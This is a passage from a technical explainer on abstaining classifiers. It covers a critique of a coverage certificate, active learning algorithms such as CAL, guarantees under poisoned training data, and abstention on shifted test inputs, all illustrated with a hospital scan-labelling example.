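Khosravani describes the certificate as competitive with the thresholds and often better. The main text supports this with curves for CIFAR-10 at 200 labels, under each of the three query rules. It gives no numerical values for selective risk, so readers cannot tell from it whether the 8,042 images certified with 50 labels include 80 mistakes or 800.

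The comparison also stops at the certificate's maximum coverage. This is partly reasonable, because a curve can't extend to inputs on which a method never answers. But with k-center and 50 labels, the cutoff restricts all five methods to the 13.85% of the pool where each is most confident. It also leaves out that a softmax threshold can be lowered until the classifier answers every image, whereas the certificate never exceeds 85.3% coverage in any of the 24 settings. A hospital that needs answers for 90% of its archive would have to combine the certificate with another rule.

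The conformal method needs labelled examples for calibration in addition to those that trained the head. If both sets came from the same 50 labels, each was small, and if the calibration labels were extra, the methods didn't get the same number of labels. Khosravani leaves such details to a supplement, along with the numerical results and the conditions under which agreement implies correctness. As of October 2026, no supplement, later version, code or independent replication appears to be public.

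### A certified label is the trained head's own prediction

Every certified label matches the trained head's prediction, because that head belongs to the version space. The agreement check can therefore make the classifier abstain, but it can't change its prediction.

All five methods, including the certificate, give the same head's predictions and differ only in which images they answer. If the head mislabels 7% of the pool and the certificate covers 80%, the selective risk is at most 7/80, or 8.75%, which it reaches if every mistake lies inside a ball. In that case, abstaining on a random fifth of the images would be better, because it would leave the risk at about 7%.

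If four out of five separately trained networks predict "dog" and the fifth predicts "cat", averaging their outputs may correct the fifth. Khosravani's version space also contains many heads, but its constraints all come from one trained head. Any head that predicted "dog" for an input certified as "cat" would violate one of those constraints, either a margin or a slope limit, so the version space excludes it by definition.

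### Conditions for a correct label

As with the consistent selective strategy, every certified label is correct if some head in Khosravani's version space labels every certified image correctly.

Another sufficient condition is that each certified ball contains images of only one class. If the expert labels the centre correctly, that label is then right for every image in the ball.

With a shared L and τ = 0, these two conditions are equivalent. This follows from the definitions:

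1. If every ball contains one class, take the head built earlier, whose scores fall at rate L inside the balls and are zero elsewhere. It belongs to the version space and labels every certified image correctly.
2. If the ball around a labelled cat contains a dog, every head in the version space labels the dog "cat". None of them is right about it.

The guarantee therefore depends on whether the classes satisfy the slope limit, meaning that no dog lies too close to a labelled cat. The true boundary between cats and dogs doesn't have to be straight, since the version space already includes curved heads.

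The bought labels can't confirm this, because the head fits all of them by construction and a ball never contains a labelled point of another class. Only labels the hospital hasn't bought could reveal a mistake.

A simple way to guarantee that every ball contains one class is to keep its radius at or below Δ, the smallest distance between two pool points with different labels. But Equilbey's figures for MNIST showed that covering a pool with balls this small can take very many labels. With features learned from labelled images, any selection method would have to label at least 28.5% to 40.8% of the pool, depending on how many images the network had learned from. Covering 80% of a pool takes fewer labels than covering all of it, because the most isolated images, which take the most labels to cover, can be left out. Even so, 50 balls with a radius of at most Δ are unlikely to hold 8,042 CIFAR-10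 images. Khosravani's balls were probably larger, in which case some of the labels inside them could be wrong.

### What 95% purity allows

A weaker assumption limits the mistakes without ruling them out. For example, suppose a pool has 10,000 images, no certified ball has a radius above r, and the purity of r is 95%, which means that 500 images have an image of another class within r.

Only those 500 can get a wrong label, because a mislabelled image lies within r of a labelled image of another class. If the certificate covers 80% of the pool, the selective risk is at most

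500 / 8,000 = 6.25%

In general the bound is (1 − purity) / coverage, which follows from a result that Yehuda and colleagues proved for nearest-neighbour classification. Guaranteeing a selective risk of at most 1% at 80% coverage would require a purity of at least 99.2%. Lower coverage weakens the guarantee if the purity stays the same. At the 13.85% coverage of k-center with 50 labels, a purity of 95% would allow a selective risk of up to 36%.

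Two extreme cases show that the actual risk can be far below the bound. In the first, a labelled cat has 499 unlabelled dogs within r, all inside its certified ball, and no other image in the pool has a neighbour of another class within r. These 500 images reduce the purity to 95%, and the certificate mislabels all 499 dogs. In the second, the cat is unlabelled and has the same 499 dogs within r, and the cat and dogs are all inside the balls of labelled dogs. The purity is again 95%, but the certificate mislabels only the cat.

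Purity also has to hold at the certified radius, which is known only after training. ProbCover estimates purity from clusters, and this estimate can be too high. For example, if one cluster mixes cats and dogs, the estimate counts their neighbourhoods as pure even when they contain both.

### When the embedding places two classes together

Suppose 100 scans in the hospital's archive have embeddings within 0.1 of one another. Sixty are benign and 40 are malignant, but the embeddings don't capture the detail that distinguishes them. The greedy rule picks a scan from this group, and the expert labels it benign. If the trained head has a margin of 0.8 at that scan and L is 2, the ball around it has a radius of 0.4 and contains the whole group. All heads in the version space then agree on "benign" for all 100 scans, so the certified label is wrong for the 40 malignant ones.

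A second label from the group might expose the problem, since a randomly chosen one would be malignant about 40% of the time. The retrained head would then have to fit different labels on two points at most 0.1 apart, so at least one of their balls would have a radius of 0.05 or less. But if the acquisition ball also covers the group, another label there adds little or no coverage, and the greedy rule picks points elsewhere as long as they add more. The rule that produces the highest certified coverage at small budgets therefore avoids the labels most likely to reveal a mixed ball.

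Scan A shows a shadow that is malignant in half of the patients who have it, and it leads to the same result. If the expert labels one such scan malignant, the certificate may give this label to every similar scan, and half of those labels will be wrong. The certificate does not abstain on these scans because it abstains only where the labels and limits allow more than one answer.

Scan B should be safer because it resembles none of the labelled scans, but this also depends on the embedding. Khosravani divides each embedding by its length, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). An image with only faint cat features can then end up at the same point as a clear photograph of a cat. In a standard ResNet-18, the 512 numbers are also never negative, so after this step no two embeddings can be more than √2 (about 1.41) apart, and an unusual image can't lie far outside the rest of the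 pool.

The certificate can also never output a class that has no bought label, so every image of that class that it certifies gets the wrong label. If labels are bought for 50 randomly chosen images from ten equally common classes, the chance that at least one class is missing is about 5%. If a condition is present in 0.5% of scans, the chance that 50 randomly chosen scans include no case of it is 78%.

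The hospital can check the certified labels directly by having the expert label a random sample of the same cases. As with a confidence threshold, certifying an error rate of at most 1% this way takes about 300 sampled cases in which the certified label is always correct. That is six times as many expert labels as were used to produce the certificate.

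## Asking for labels one at a time where hypotheses disagree

If the hospital's expert labels the scans one at a time, each label can help decide which scan to label next. Researchers call this active learning. In 1994, David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published a simple way to do it, which now goes by their initials, CAL. The algorithm goes through unlabelled inputs in the order they arrive and does one of two things with each:

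- If two hypotheses in the version space give the input different labels, CAL requests the true label and removes the hypotheses that conflict with it.
- If all the hypotheses agree, CAL infers their common label and moves on.

CAL infers a label only when every hypothesis in the version space agrees on it. In a realizable problem with correct labels, inferred labels are therefore always right and remove no hypotheses. So at every stage, CAL has the same version space as a learner that has requested all the labels so far.

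### Fourteen labels instead of a thousand

Suppose the hypotheses are cut-offs, the true cut-off is 0.5, and 1,000 inputs arrive at random from the range 0 to 1. CAL requests a label only if the new input is closer to 0.5 than every earlier input on the same side. Of the first t inputs, two are the closest on their respective sides, and the newest input is equally likely to be any of the t, so the chance that CAL requests its label is about 2/t. Adding up these chances, with a small correction for early steps when one side may still be empty, gives an average of 13.6 labels. CAL infers the other 986 or so, and by the 1,000th input the chance of a request is only 0.2%.

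A learner that has the whole pool in advance can use binary search. It sorts the inputs, requests the label of the middle one, and repeats on the half that still contains the cut-off. The cut-off can divide 1,000 inputs in 1,001 ways, so ten labels are always enough (2¹⁰ is 1,024). CAL needs more because it takes inputs as they come, and many of the inputs it queries lie near the edge of the remaining gap. With 10,000 inputs, CAL needs about 18 labels and binary search needs at most 14.

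In *Lecture 14*, Jamieson, Cano and colleagues (2018) prove that, for a finite hypothesis class, a fixed number of labels halves r, the largest error rate in the version space. Let θ be the disagreement coefficient.

1. The disagreement region contains at most a share θ · r of all inputs.
2. The learner buys 2θ ln(|H|/δ) labels for random inputs from this region. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that still fits is wrong on at most 1/(2θ) of the region.
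3. Outside the region, no remaining hypothesis makes a mistake. The new error rate is therefore at most θ · r · 1/(2θ) = r/2.

With 1,000 possible cut-offs and 95% confidence, ten halvings bring the error rate below 0.1% and take about 490 labels by this bound. The corresponding bound for randomly chosen labels is about 9,900. Both bounds far exceed the number of labels needed to learn a cut-off, but the first grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the target error rate, and the second grows with 1/ε. Researchers call this difference exponential savings.

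CAL can also fail to save any labels. On the two arcs described earlier, every unlabelled point is in the disagreement region, so CAL requests every label. With linear heads, which disagree on almost the whole archive, it would use up the hospital's labelling budget on the first 50 scans, whatever they showed.

CAL is also unusually vulnerable to wrong labels. Suppose the expert mistakenly labels the input 0.3 positive. CAL then infers "positive" for everything above 0.3 and never requests labels for the inputs from 0.3 to 0.5, a fifth of the total. A learner that requested labels for random inputs would soon receive a negative one in that range, and its version space would become empty, revealing an error. CAL's version space never becomes empty, because CAL requests a label only when each possible answer fits some remaining hypothesis.

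### Abstention and label requests

CAL requests a label on exactly those inputs where the consistent selective strategy, given the same labels, would abstain. Let a(t) be the strategy's average abstention rate after t random labels. The average number of labels that CAL requests among m inputs is then

N(m) = a(0) + a(1) + … + a(m − 1)

A low abstention rate therefore means few requests. If a(t) is at most c/t for some constant c, the sum is at most 1 + c(1 + ln m), which grows only logarithmically. The converse also holds. The agreement region never shrinks, so a(t) never increases, and a(m) is at most the average of the terms in the sum, N(m)/m. If N(m) grows only as a power of log m, the abstention rate must fall almost as fast as 1/m.

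For cut-offs, a(t) is about 2/t, which gives the 14 labels. If the abstention rate fell only as 1/√t, CAL would request about 200 labels among 10,000 inputs. That is still far fewer than labelling every input, but the number of labels would grow as √m.

This short argument concerns averages. *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) showed that active learning reduces to selective classification while preserving fast rates. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv credit that paper and Wiener's 2013 doctoral thesis with showing that the consistent selective strategy has fast coverage exactly when CAL has exponential savings. Earlier coverage results therefore also apply to label requests. For linear classifiers on Gaussian clusters, the abstention rate of order (log m)^(d²)/m implies that CAL's requests grow at most as a power of log m. In 512 dimensions, this bound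 is no more useful than the coverage bound it comes from.

### Inferring labels when the real ones are noisy

With noisy labels, CAL may discard the best hypothesis. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv therefore combine its rule for requesting labels with the tolerance for errors in ILESS. Their algorithm, Active-ILESS, processes the inputs in batches that double in size:

1. During a batch, the set G of remaining hypotheses stays fixed. If they all agree on an input, the algorithm gives it their common label. If they disagree, it requests the true label.
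2. At the end of the batch, it finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the batch, counting the inferred labels as if they were real.
3. The new G contains every hypothesis whose error rate on the batch is within the ILESS allowance of that minimum. The algorithm then starts a new batch with no examples.

Some inferred labels will differ from the ones the expert would have given, about 5% of them if noise flips 5% of the labels. This doesn't harm the search for the best hypothesis f*, because as long as f* is in G, every inferred label is the one f* gives. Replacing real labels with inferred ones therefore lowers the error rate of f* by at least as much as that of any other hypothesis, so f* remains the best.

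Gelbhart and El-Yaniv prove that three properties are equivalent: a fast-shrinking abstention rate, a disagreement coefficient that grows at most as a power of log(1/r) as the radius r shrinks, and exponential label savings for Active-ILESS. When labels are noisy, the definitions of "fast" and "exponential" allow an extra term proportional to R(f*), the error rate of the best hypothesis.

After a batch of T inputs, the disagreement region of G contains at most a fraction θ · (5R(f*) + 14A/T) of all inputs, where θ is the disagreement coefficient and A is the logarithmic quantity from the ILESS bound. The next batch is about twice as large, so the number of label requests in it is at most of the order of θ · (R(f*) · T + A). Summing over the roughly log₂ m batches gives a total of at most the order of θ · (R(f*) · m + A log m) requests.

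G doesn't change during a batch, so every input in the batch has the same chance of needing a label. This chance is the abstention rate of a selective classifier that abstains where the hypotheses in G disagree. If 500 of the last 50,000 inputs needed labels, the abstention rate is probably close to 1%.

**A low abstention rate bounds the disagreement coefficient.** If a hypothesis h disagrees with f* on a point z but differs from it on at most 1/m of all inputs, then with probability at least 1/4, none of m random examples falls where h and f* differ. The examples then don't determine which of the two is best, so a classifier that must match the best hypothesis has to abstain on z. Its abstention rate is therefore at least about a quarter of the probability of all such points. If it abstains on at most c/m of inputs, such points make up at most about 4c/m of inputs, which is 4c times the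 radius 1/m.

The last part applies to any selective classifier that must match f*, not just ILESS. Active-ILESS is similar to earlier algorithms, and its main purpose is to make this comparison possible.

Noise limits how many labels active learning can save. Let R(f*) be the error rate of the best hypothesis. When ε is well below R(f*), a learner that gets labels for randomly drawn examples needs about R(f*)/ε² labels to come within ε of R(f*), ignoring constants and logarithms. Active-ILESS needs about R(f*)²/ε². If R(f*) is 5%, that is one twentieth as many, but both numbers quadruple when ε halves. Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that for some problems no active learner can improve on R(f*)²/ε² by more than logarithmic factors.

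### Removing as many hypotheses as possible

CAL accepts any input on which hypotheses disagree, even if 99% of them give it the same label. With a fixed pool, the hospital can look for the most informative input instead. Suppose it assigns each hypothesis a prior probability. Among the hypotheses still in the version space, let a be the total probability of those that label x positive and b that of those that label it negative. A positive label removes b, and a negative one removes a. The expected amount removed is

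[a/(a + b)] · b + [b/(a + b)] · a = 2ab/(a + b)

Generalised binary search always requests the label of the input that divides the probability of the remaining hypotheses most evenly. When the hypotheses are cut-offs with equal probabilities, this is ordinary binary search.

Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause analysed such strategies in 2011 using adaptive submodularity, which extends submodularity from fixed sets of items to choices that depend on earlier answers. It requires that the expected benefit of a request never increase as more answers come in. Removing hypotheses has this property because further labels can never increase a or b, and their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), never rises when either falls.

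Because a label's expected benefit diminishes as others are collected, choosing the most useful label at each step requires, on average, at most a logarithmic factor more labels than the best strategy. For generalised binary search, Sanjoy Dasgupta had already proved in 2004 that the average number of labels needed to identify the true hypothesis is at most 4 ln(1/p_min) times the smallest possible average, where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. With 1,001 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 28. Golovin and Krause's theorem covers many other problems, but they later corrected its proof, and the corrected version squares the logarithm.

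Generalised binary search is compared with the best possible strategy for that class, which may itself need many labels. In the example of the 100 rare findings, exactly one is malignant. Seven yes-or-no answers could distinguish the 100 hypotheses if each answer ruled out about half of those remaining, but no scan divides them that way. Labelling a scan with an untested finding tests only one hypothesis, so even the best strategy, which here is generalised binary search, needs about 50 labels on average.

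### Fewer hypotheses or more forced labels

When a classifier can abstain, the goal of requesting labels is to get the remaining hypotheses to agree on as much of the pool as possible. The best label to request for this can differ from the best one for identifying the true hypothesis, which isn't required.

Suppose a pool has one input at 0.5 and nine at 0.8, and the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A positive label at 0.5 means all ten inputs are positive, while a negative label there tells us the label of only that input. Either label at 0.8 tells us the labels of all nine inputs there. There is a 20% chance that it is negative, in which case the input at 0.5 must be negative too.

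| Label requested | Share of hypotheses removed, on average | Inputs with a forced label, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 32% | 9.2 |

Generalised binary search queries the label at 0.5, although a label at 0.8 would let the classifier answer almost four more inputs on average. Many of the hypotheses that the label at 0.5 rules out differ only where the pool has no inputs.

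The hospital could choose labels greedily by the expected number of forced labels, but Golovin and Krause's guarantee would not apply. Suppose the pool is 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9, and the positive inputs form one interval. A first label at 0.3 forces only itself, whether it is positive or negative. If the learner already knows that 0.7 is positive, a positive label at 0.3 forces four labels, from 0.3 to 0.6, and a negative one forces three, from 0.1 to 0.3. The benefit of asking about 0.3 increases with more information, so the number of forced labels is not adaptive submodular.

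### Abstaining to save labels

Under noise, a learner can waste labels on inputs whose labels stay nearly random however many it collects. Suppose a pool contains only copies of one scan, and the probability of malignancy is either 50.1% or 49.9%. A learner that can't abstain has to find out which. Doing so with 95% confidence takes about 680,000 labels, yet a wrong choice raises the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points. In general, distinguishing a probability of 1/2 + ε from 1/2 − ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, and active learning can't reduce this.

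Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, avoid this obstacle by letting the classifier abstain for a loss of 1/2 − γ, slightly below the average loss from a random guess. With γ = 0.01, the loss from abstaining is 0.49. On the scan in this example, the better of the two answers is wrong 49.9% of the time, so abstaining has a lower expected loss than either answer, and it requires no labels.

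Their learner's total loss, including the price of its abstentions, must be within ε of the error rate of the best classifier in the class that always answers. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of labels needed, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most of the order of

(d · θ(ε/γ) / γ²) · log²(d / (γεδ))

If the disagreement coefficient θ stays bounded, as it does for cut-offs, the number of labels grows only as log²(1/ε). This holds for any pattern of noise, even if the class doesn't contain the best possible rule. Kääriäinen had shown that a class without that rule can require 1/ε² labels even when there is no noise.

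When the penalty for abstaining is 0.49, the factor 1/γ² is 10,000, so the savings appear only at very high accuracy. The next table sets the unstated constants to 1 and uses cut-offs with δ = 0.05, so it shows only the rough scale.

| Target ε | Learner that must answer, 1/ε² | Abstention costs 0.49 | Abstention costs 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 million | 4.2 million | 30,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 5.7 million | 42,000 |

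Lowering the penalty for abstaining saves far more labels, but the learner may then abstain on more inputs. A penalty just below one half discourages unnecessary abstention. If noise flips a quarter of the labels, following the true rule gives an expected loss of 0.25 per input, so abstaining at a penalty of 0.49 would be much worse. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that their algorithm rarely abstains in such cases.

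The guarantee is weaker than that of ILESS, which must match the best hypothesis whenever it answers. This classifier may answer differently from the best hypothesis on a small share of inputs. The algorithm is also impractical because it must maintain a version space and, like LESS, find the hypothesis with the fewest errors.

In 2022, Zhu and Nowak, in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, replaced those steps with least-squares regression. Each hypothesis now predicts the probability that an input is positive, and the main result assumes that one of them gives the true probability everywhere. The algorithm keeps the hypotheses whose squared error on the labels so far is close to the minimum. For each new input, it computes the lowest and highest probability that these hypotheses give. With γ = 0.01, three cases can occur:

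| Range of probabilities | Output | Label requested? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 to 0.80 | positive | no |
| 0.494 to 0.507 | abstain | no |
| 0.46 to 0.58 | current best guess | yes |

If the whole range is on one side of one half, the best answer is clear. If the range lies between 0.49 and 0.51, abstaining has no higher expected loss than either answer. The algorithm requests a label only when the range includes one half and extends beyond 0.49 or 0.51. Such a range is always wider than γ.

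This is why inputs with a probability near one half stop using up the label budget. The shadow in scan A, for example, is malignant in exactly half of patients, so the range always includes one half, and a learner that requests labels until it can determine which one is more likely will never stop. With abstention, the learner stops once the range is no wider than 0.01, which takes at most about 38,000 labels for a single repeated scan at 95% confidence, however small ε is.

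Gelbhart and El-Yaniv point out the same weakness in their own method. It requests labels where it has too few examples, but also in noisy places where the best hypothesis does poorly and more labels can't reduce the error. Zhu and Nowak prove a lower bound for learners that request labels wherever they can't tell whether the probability is above or below one half. For every sufficiently large budget B, there is a problem on which any such learner has an excess error of at least the order of 1/B. Their own algorithm reaches the target ε on the same problem.

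The reduction in labels depends on comparing the learner with classifiers that always answer. If it were compared with the best classifier that may also abstain, the learner would have to determine whether a probability is just above or just below 0.49 to know whether to abstain. Zhu and Nowak note that this again takes about 1/ε² labels.

Their bound on the number of labels is of the order of θ′ · D/γ², times logarithmic factors, where D measures the size of the class and θ′ is a version of the disagreement coefficient for predicted probabilities. For linear functions of d numbers, θ′ is at most d for any input distribution, and D is of the order of d. With the hospital's 512-number embeddings and γ = 0.01, this gives about 2.6 billion labels before logarithms and constants. If the penalty for abstaining is only 0.1, as in the first example of Chow's rule, γ is 0.4 and the figure falls to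 about 1.6 million, still far more than the archive's 10,000 scans.

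## Agreement under poisoned training data and shifted test inputs

In an earlier example, one accidental wrong label removed the true cut-off from the version space, and the remaining hypotheses then agreed on wrong answers without warning. An adversary can cause the same failure on purpose by changing the training data, which is known as poisoning, and can choose which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

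Suppose ten labelled inputs lie at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the true cut-off is 0.55. The inputs up to 0.5 are then negative and the rest positive. To make the classifier wrongly label 0.52 positive, the adversary flips the label at 0.5. Every cut-off that fits the data is now above 0.4 and no higher than 0.5, so they all label 0.52 positive. LESS offers no guarantee here either, because it assumes random sampling.

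### How much corruption a prediction can withstand

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, attach a corruption limit to each prediction. For an input x, their learner outputs a label y and a level η. The learner is robustly-reliable if y is correct whenever two conditions hold:

- The true classifier belongs to the hypothesis class.
- The adversary changed at most a share η of the training examples.

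The adversary may change inputs as well as labels. It may also know x in advance and use its whole budget to make the learner fail on x. A negative level counts as an abstention.

The best rule is again agreement, but among more hypotheses. If the adversary changed at most a share η of the examples, the true classifier h* misclassifies at most a share η of the altered sample. The learner therefore keeps every hypothesis with a training error of at most η, and the level for x is the largest η at which all of them still agree about x. To find this level, the learner needs only the two fits used for the disbelief index, one for each label of x. It outputs the label with fewer training errors, and the guarantee holds if the adversary changed fewer examples than the larger of the two error counts. If the counts are equal, the learner abstains.

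The table applies this to the ten labels after the adversary has flipped the one at 0.5.

| New input | Fewest errors if negative | Fewest errors if positive | Output | Changes it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 4 | negative | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 | negative | 1 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0 | positive | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0 | positive | 1 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 0 | positive | 3 |

The label for 0.52 is still wrong, but its guarantee holds only if the data is untouched. A user who wants protection against one change would treat it as an abstention. The disbelief index is the difference between the two counts, but here the larger count matters by itself, because if the best hypothesis makes two errors, the adversary must have made at least two changes.

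Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give such guarantees on more inputs. Suppose a hypothesis h′ disagrees with h* on x and on 2k of the training inputs. The adversary relabels k of those training inputs to match h′. The resulting sample is k changes away from both the one h* would produce and the one h′ would produce, so no learner can tell which hypothesis is true. Protection against k changes is therefore possible only where h* agrees with every hypothesis that differs from it on at most 2k training inputs. With the ten original labels and k = 1, those hypotheses are the cut-offs above 0.3 and up to 0.8. Whichever example the adversary changes, the learner can still guarantee its answers on inputs up to 0.3 and from 0.8 upwards, which is half the range.

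The disagreement coefficient turns this into a bound on coverage. For linear classifiers through the origin, with inputs spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, coverage is at least

1 − π√d · (2η + ε)

where ε allows for the randomness of the sample. With nine dimensions, 1% of the data poisoned and ε = 0.1%, the learner can vouch for just over 80% of inputs. An ε that small takes on the order of d/ε² examples, or about nine million before constants. In 512 dimensions, the bound reaches zero once the adversary controls 0.7% of the data, however large the sample.

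If no hypothesis in the class is right everywhere, the guarantee is weaker. An adversary can then cause a confident mistake, but only where every low-error hypothesis makes the same mistake.

### Correct predictions and unchanged predictions

Most earlier certificates against poisoning guarantee only that the attack did not change the prediction. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, for example, split the training data into parts, train one classifier on each part and take a majority vote. Suppose 38 of 50 classifiers vote "benign" and 12 vote "malignant". Flipping one training label affects one part and so changes at most one vote. After 12 flips, "benign" still leads by at least 26 to 24, so the certificate covers up to 12 flips, whether or not "benign" is correct.

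Balcan and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that ignores its training data and always outputs "negative". It gets a stability certificate for any amount of poisoning, although it is wrong on every positive input. It can't be robustly-reliable unless "always negative" is the only hypothesis in the class.

Stability certificates need no assumption about the true classifier, and they are achievable for more classes. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves that any class learnable without an attack stays learnable with stability certificates if the number of changed examples grows more slowly than the sample. The paper also shows that, for linear classifiers through the origin, an adversary who controls a fixed share of the data can defeat every learner on some distributions. In its experiments, accurate models such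 as convolutional networks tended to be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning than simpler ones, and two common forms of regularisation did not help.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a fixed share η of the training data is poisoned, the best error rate a learner can guarantee when it must answer every input is proportional to η times the VC dimension. The paper's method certifies that its answers to most inputs are stable and keeps the overall error rate near this limit, but it doesn't identify which of the stable answers are correct.

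### Hypothesis classes that can fit any label

When the hypothesis class is very flexible, a robustly-reliable learner has to abstain on nearly every input even without an attack, as the agreement rule did for linear heads on the hospital's archive. Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, avoid this by counting only hypotheses below a chosen level of complexity. The user specifies b, the maximum number of poisoned examples the adversary may have added. The learner outputs a label and a complexity limit, and the label is correct if the true classifier's complexity is below the limit. The optimal learner can guarantee its label on exactly those inputs where all sufficiently simple hypotheses with at most b training errors agree.

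This adversary can add examples but can't remove or alter any. Every hypothesis with at most b errors on the enlarged sample also has at most b errors on the clean part. Added examples therefore can't enlarge the set of hypotheses that must agree, so coverage is lowest when the adversary adds nothing.

One of the complexity measures is 1/r, where r, the local margin, is the distance from x to the nearest point that the hypothesis labels differently. If a hypothesis labels x "malignant" and makes at most b errors, its local margin is at most the distance from x to the (b + 1)th closest benign example, because it must label at least one of the b + 1 closest benign examples correctly. Some hypothesis always achieves this distance, since the class contains every possible function.

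For example, suppose a new scan's embedding is at distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from those of the three closest benign scans, and at distances 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 from those of the three closest malignant scans.

| Poisoned examples allowed | Largest margin if "benign" | Largest margin if "malignant" | "Benign" is correct if the true margin exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
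| 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Tolerating more poisoned examples requires a stronger assumption about how far the scan is from the true boundary. Khosravani's certificate uses a Lipschitz bound for the same purpose, to prevent the label from changing within m/L of a labelled point. That distance comes from a trained head, whereas here the user has to supply it.

Blum and Saless also measure the complexity of a function on a line by how often it switches between positive and negative. A function needs only one switch to fit negative labels at 0.1 and 0.35 and positive labels at 0.6 and 0.9, but three if it also labels 0.2 positive. So if the true function has at most two switches, 0.2 must be negative. For a true function with c switches, about (b + 1)c/ε random clean examples, times logarithmic factors, are enough to certify the labels of all but a fraction ε of inputs. The proof requires at least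 b + 1 examples in a narrow interval on each side of every switch. Any hypothesis with at most b errors must then switch in the same places.

Computation can still be an obstacle, depending on the measure. For the switch measure, tables prepared during training give a quick answer for each new input. Computing a measure that uses the smallest margin over all the examples is practical with two classes but NP-hard with three or more.

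### Test inputs from a different distribution

The consistent selective strategy's guarantee still holds when test inputs look nothing like the training data, but the strategy may have poor coverage. Kalai and Kanade (2021) note in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that it can abstain on every test input even when training and test inputs have the same distribution, as it did on the two arcs.

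Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, accept a few errors to avoid this. They assume n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled test inputs that may come from any distribution Q or from an adversary who has inspected the trained classifier. The true classifier must belong to the class and must be the same for training and test inputs. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses the unlabelled test inputs to decide where to abstain:

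1. Train a classifier h that fits all the labels.
2. Look for another hypothesis that fits all the labels but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs that still have an answer.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the earlier example, exactly one of 100 rare findings is malignant. After 1,000 random labels, 37 findings had not appeared in any labelled scan, so any of them could be the malignant one. Suppose a new disease then spreads, and a test set of 1,000 scans contains 200 scans with B, one of these 37 findings, and one scan with each of the other 36. The trained classifier h marks one of those 36, A, as malignant. With ε = 5%, Rejectron finds that "B is malignant" fits all the labels and disagrees with h on 201 scans, so it abstains on these. Every other hypothesis that fits the labels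 now disagrees with h on at most one remaining scan, so the algorithm stops. It answers 799 scans with at most one error, while the consistent selective strategy would abstain on 236.

The error bound holds because the true classifier fits the labels, so the search could have picked it. When the algorithm stops, h and the true classifier disagree on at most a share ε of the test inputs among those answered. The bound on abstention holds because every hypothesis that the search picks agrees with h on all the training inputs, and a hypothesis that does so rarely disagrees with h on new inputs from P. For a class of VC dimension d, errors on the test set and abstentions on inputs that the adversary left alone both stay, with probability at least 1 − δ, at or below

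√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For cut-offs with 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, this is 5.4%. For linear heads on 512 numbers, it stays above 100% until there are about 15,000 labels. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on √(d/n) and the need for unlabelled test inputs are both unavoidable in general. The abstention rate on Q may exceed the rate on P by up to the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

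They also tested a version that chooses where to abstain without using labels. In one test on handwritten letters, they trained the classifier on lower-case letters and mixed capitals into the test set. In another, they imitated a spammer by repeating images the classifier got wrong. The simplest version kept accuracy high and abstained mostly on the capitals and the repeated images.

Kalai and Kanade count each abstention as a fixed loss α, as in Chow's rule, and choose the abstentions that minimise the worst possible total loss over all hypotheses in the version space. The program can calculate this worst case because it depends only on the training labels and the unlabelled test inputs. Suppose α = 0.1 and the test set, without the outbreak, has one scan for each of the 37 unseen findings. Answering everything risks a loss of 2, from one error on the scan that h marks malignant and one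 on the truly malignant scan. Abstaining on all 37 gives a loss of 3.7. The best choice is to abstain only on the scan that h marks malignant, which gives a loss of at most 1.1.

The expected loss per test input is at most

α · |P − Q| + (2d · log₂ 3n) / n

where |P − Q| is the total variation distance. For cut-offs with 10,000 labels, the second term is 0.3%. If half of the test inputs come from a region that the training data never covered, the first term adds 5% at α = 0.1. A learner that knew P and Q could guarantee little more. The second term shrinks almost as 1/n, faster than the bound for Rejectron, because the method only has to limit the total loss and not abstentions on P separately.

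Both methods need an algorithm that finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors. They run it on the test inputs, each given the opposite of h's label, together with many copies of the labelled examples, so one fit tests many inputs at once. Noise weakens the guarantees considerably. If the best hypothesis has an error rate of 1% on both distributions, no learner of this kind can guarantee errors and abstentions below the order of √0.01, or 10%.

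### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), by Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, introduced a model for online services, which can't wait for a complete test set. In each of T rounds, the learner receives either a fresh input from a clean distribution or one injected by an adversary, and never finds out which. It answers or abstains, then sees the label, which is correct even for injected inputs (a "clean-label" attack). Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

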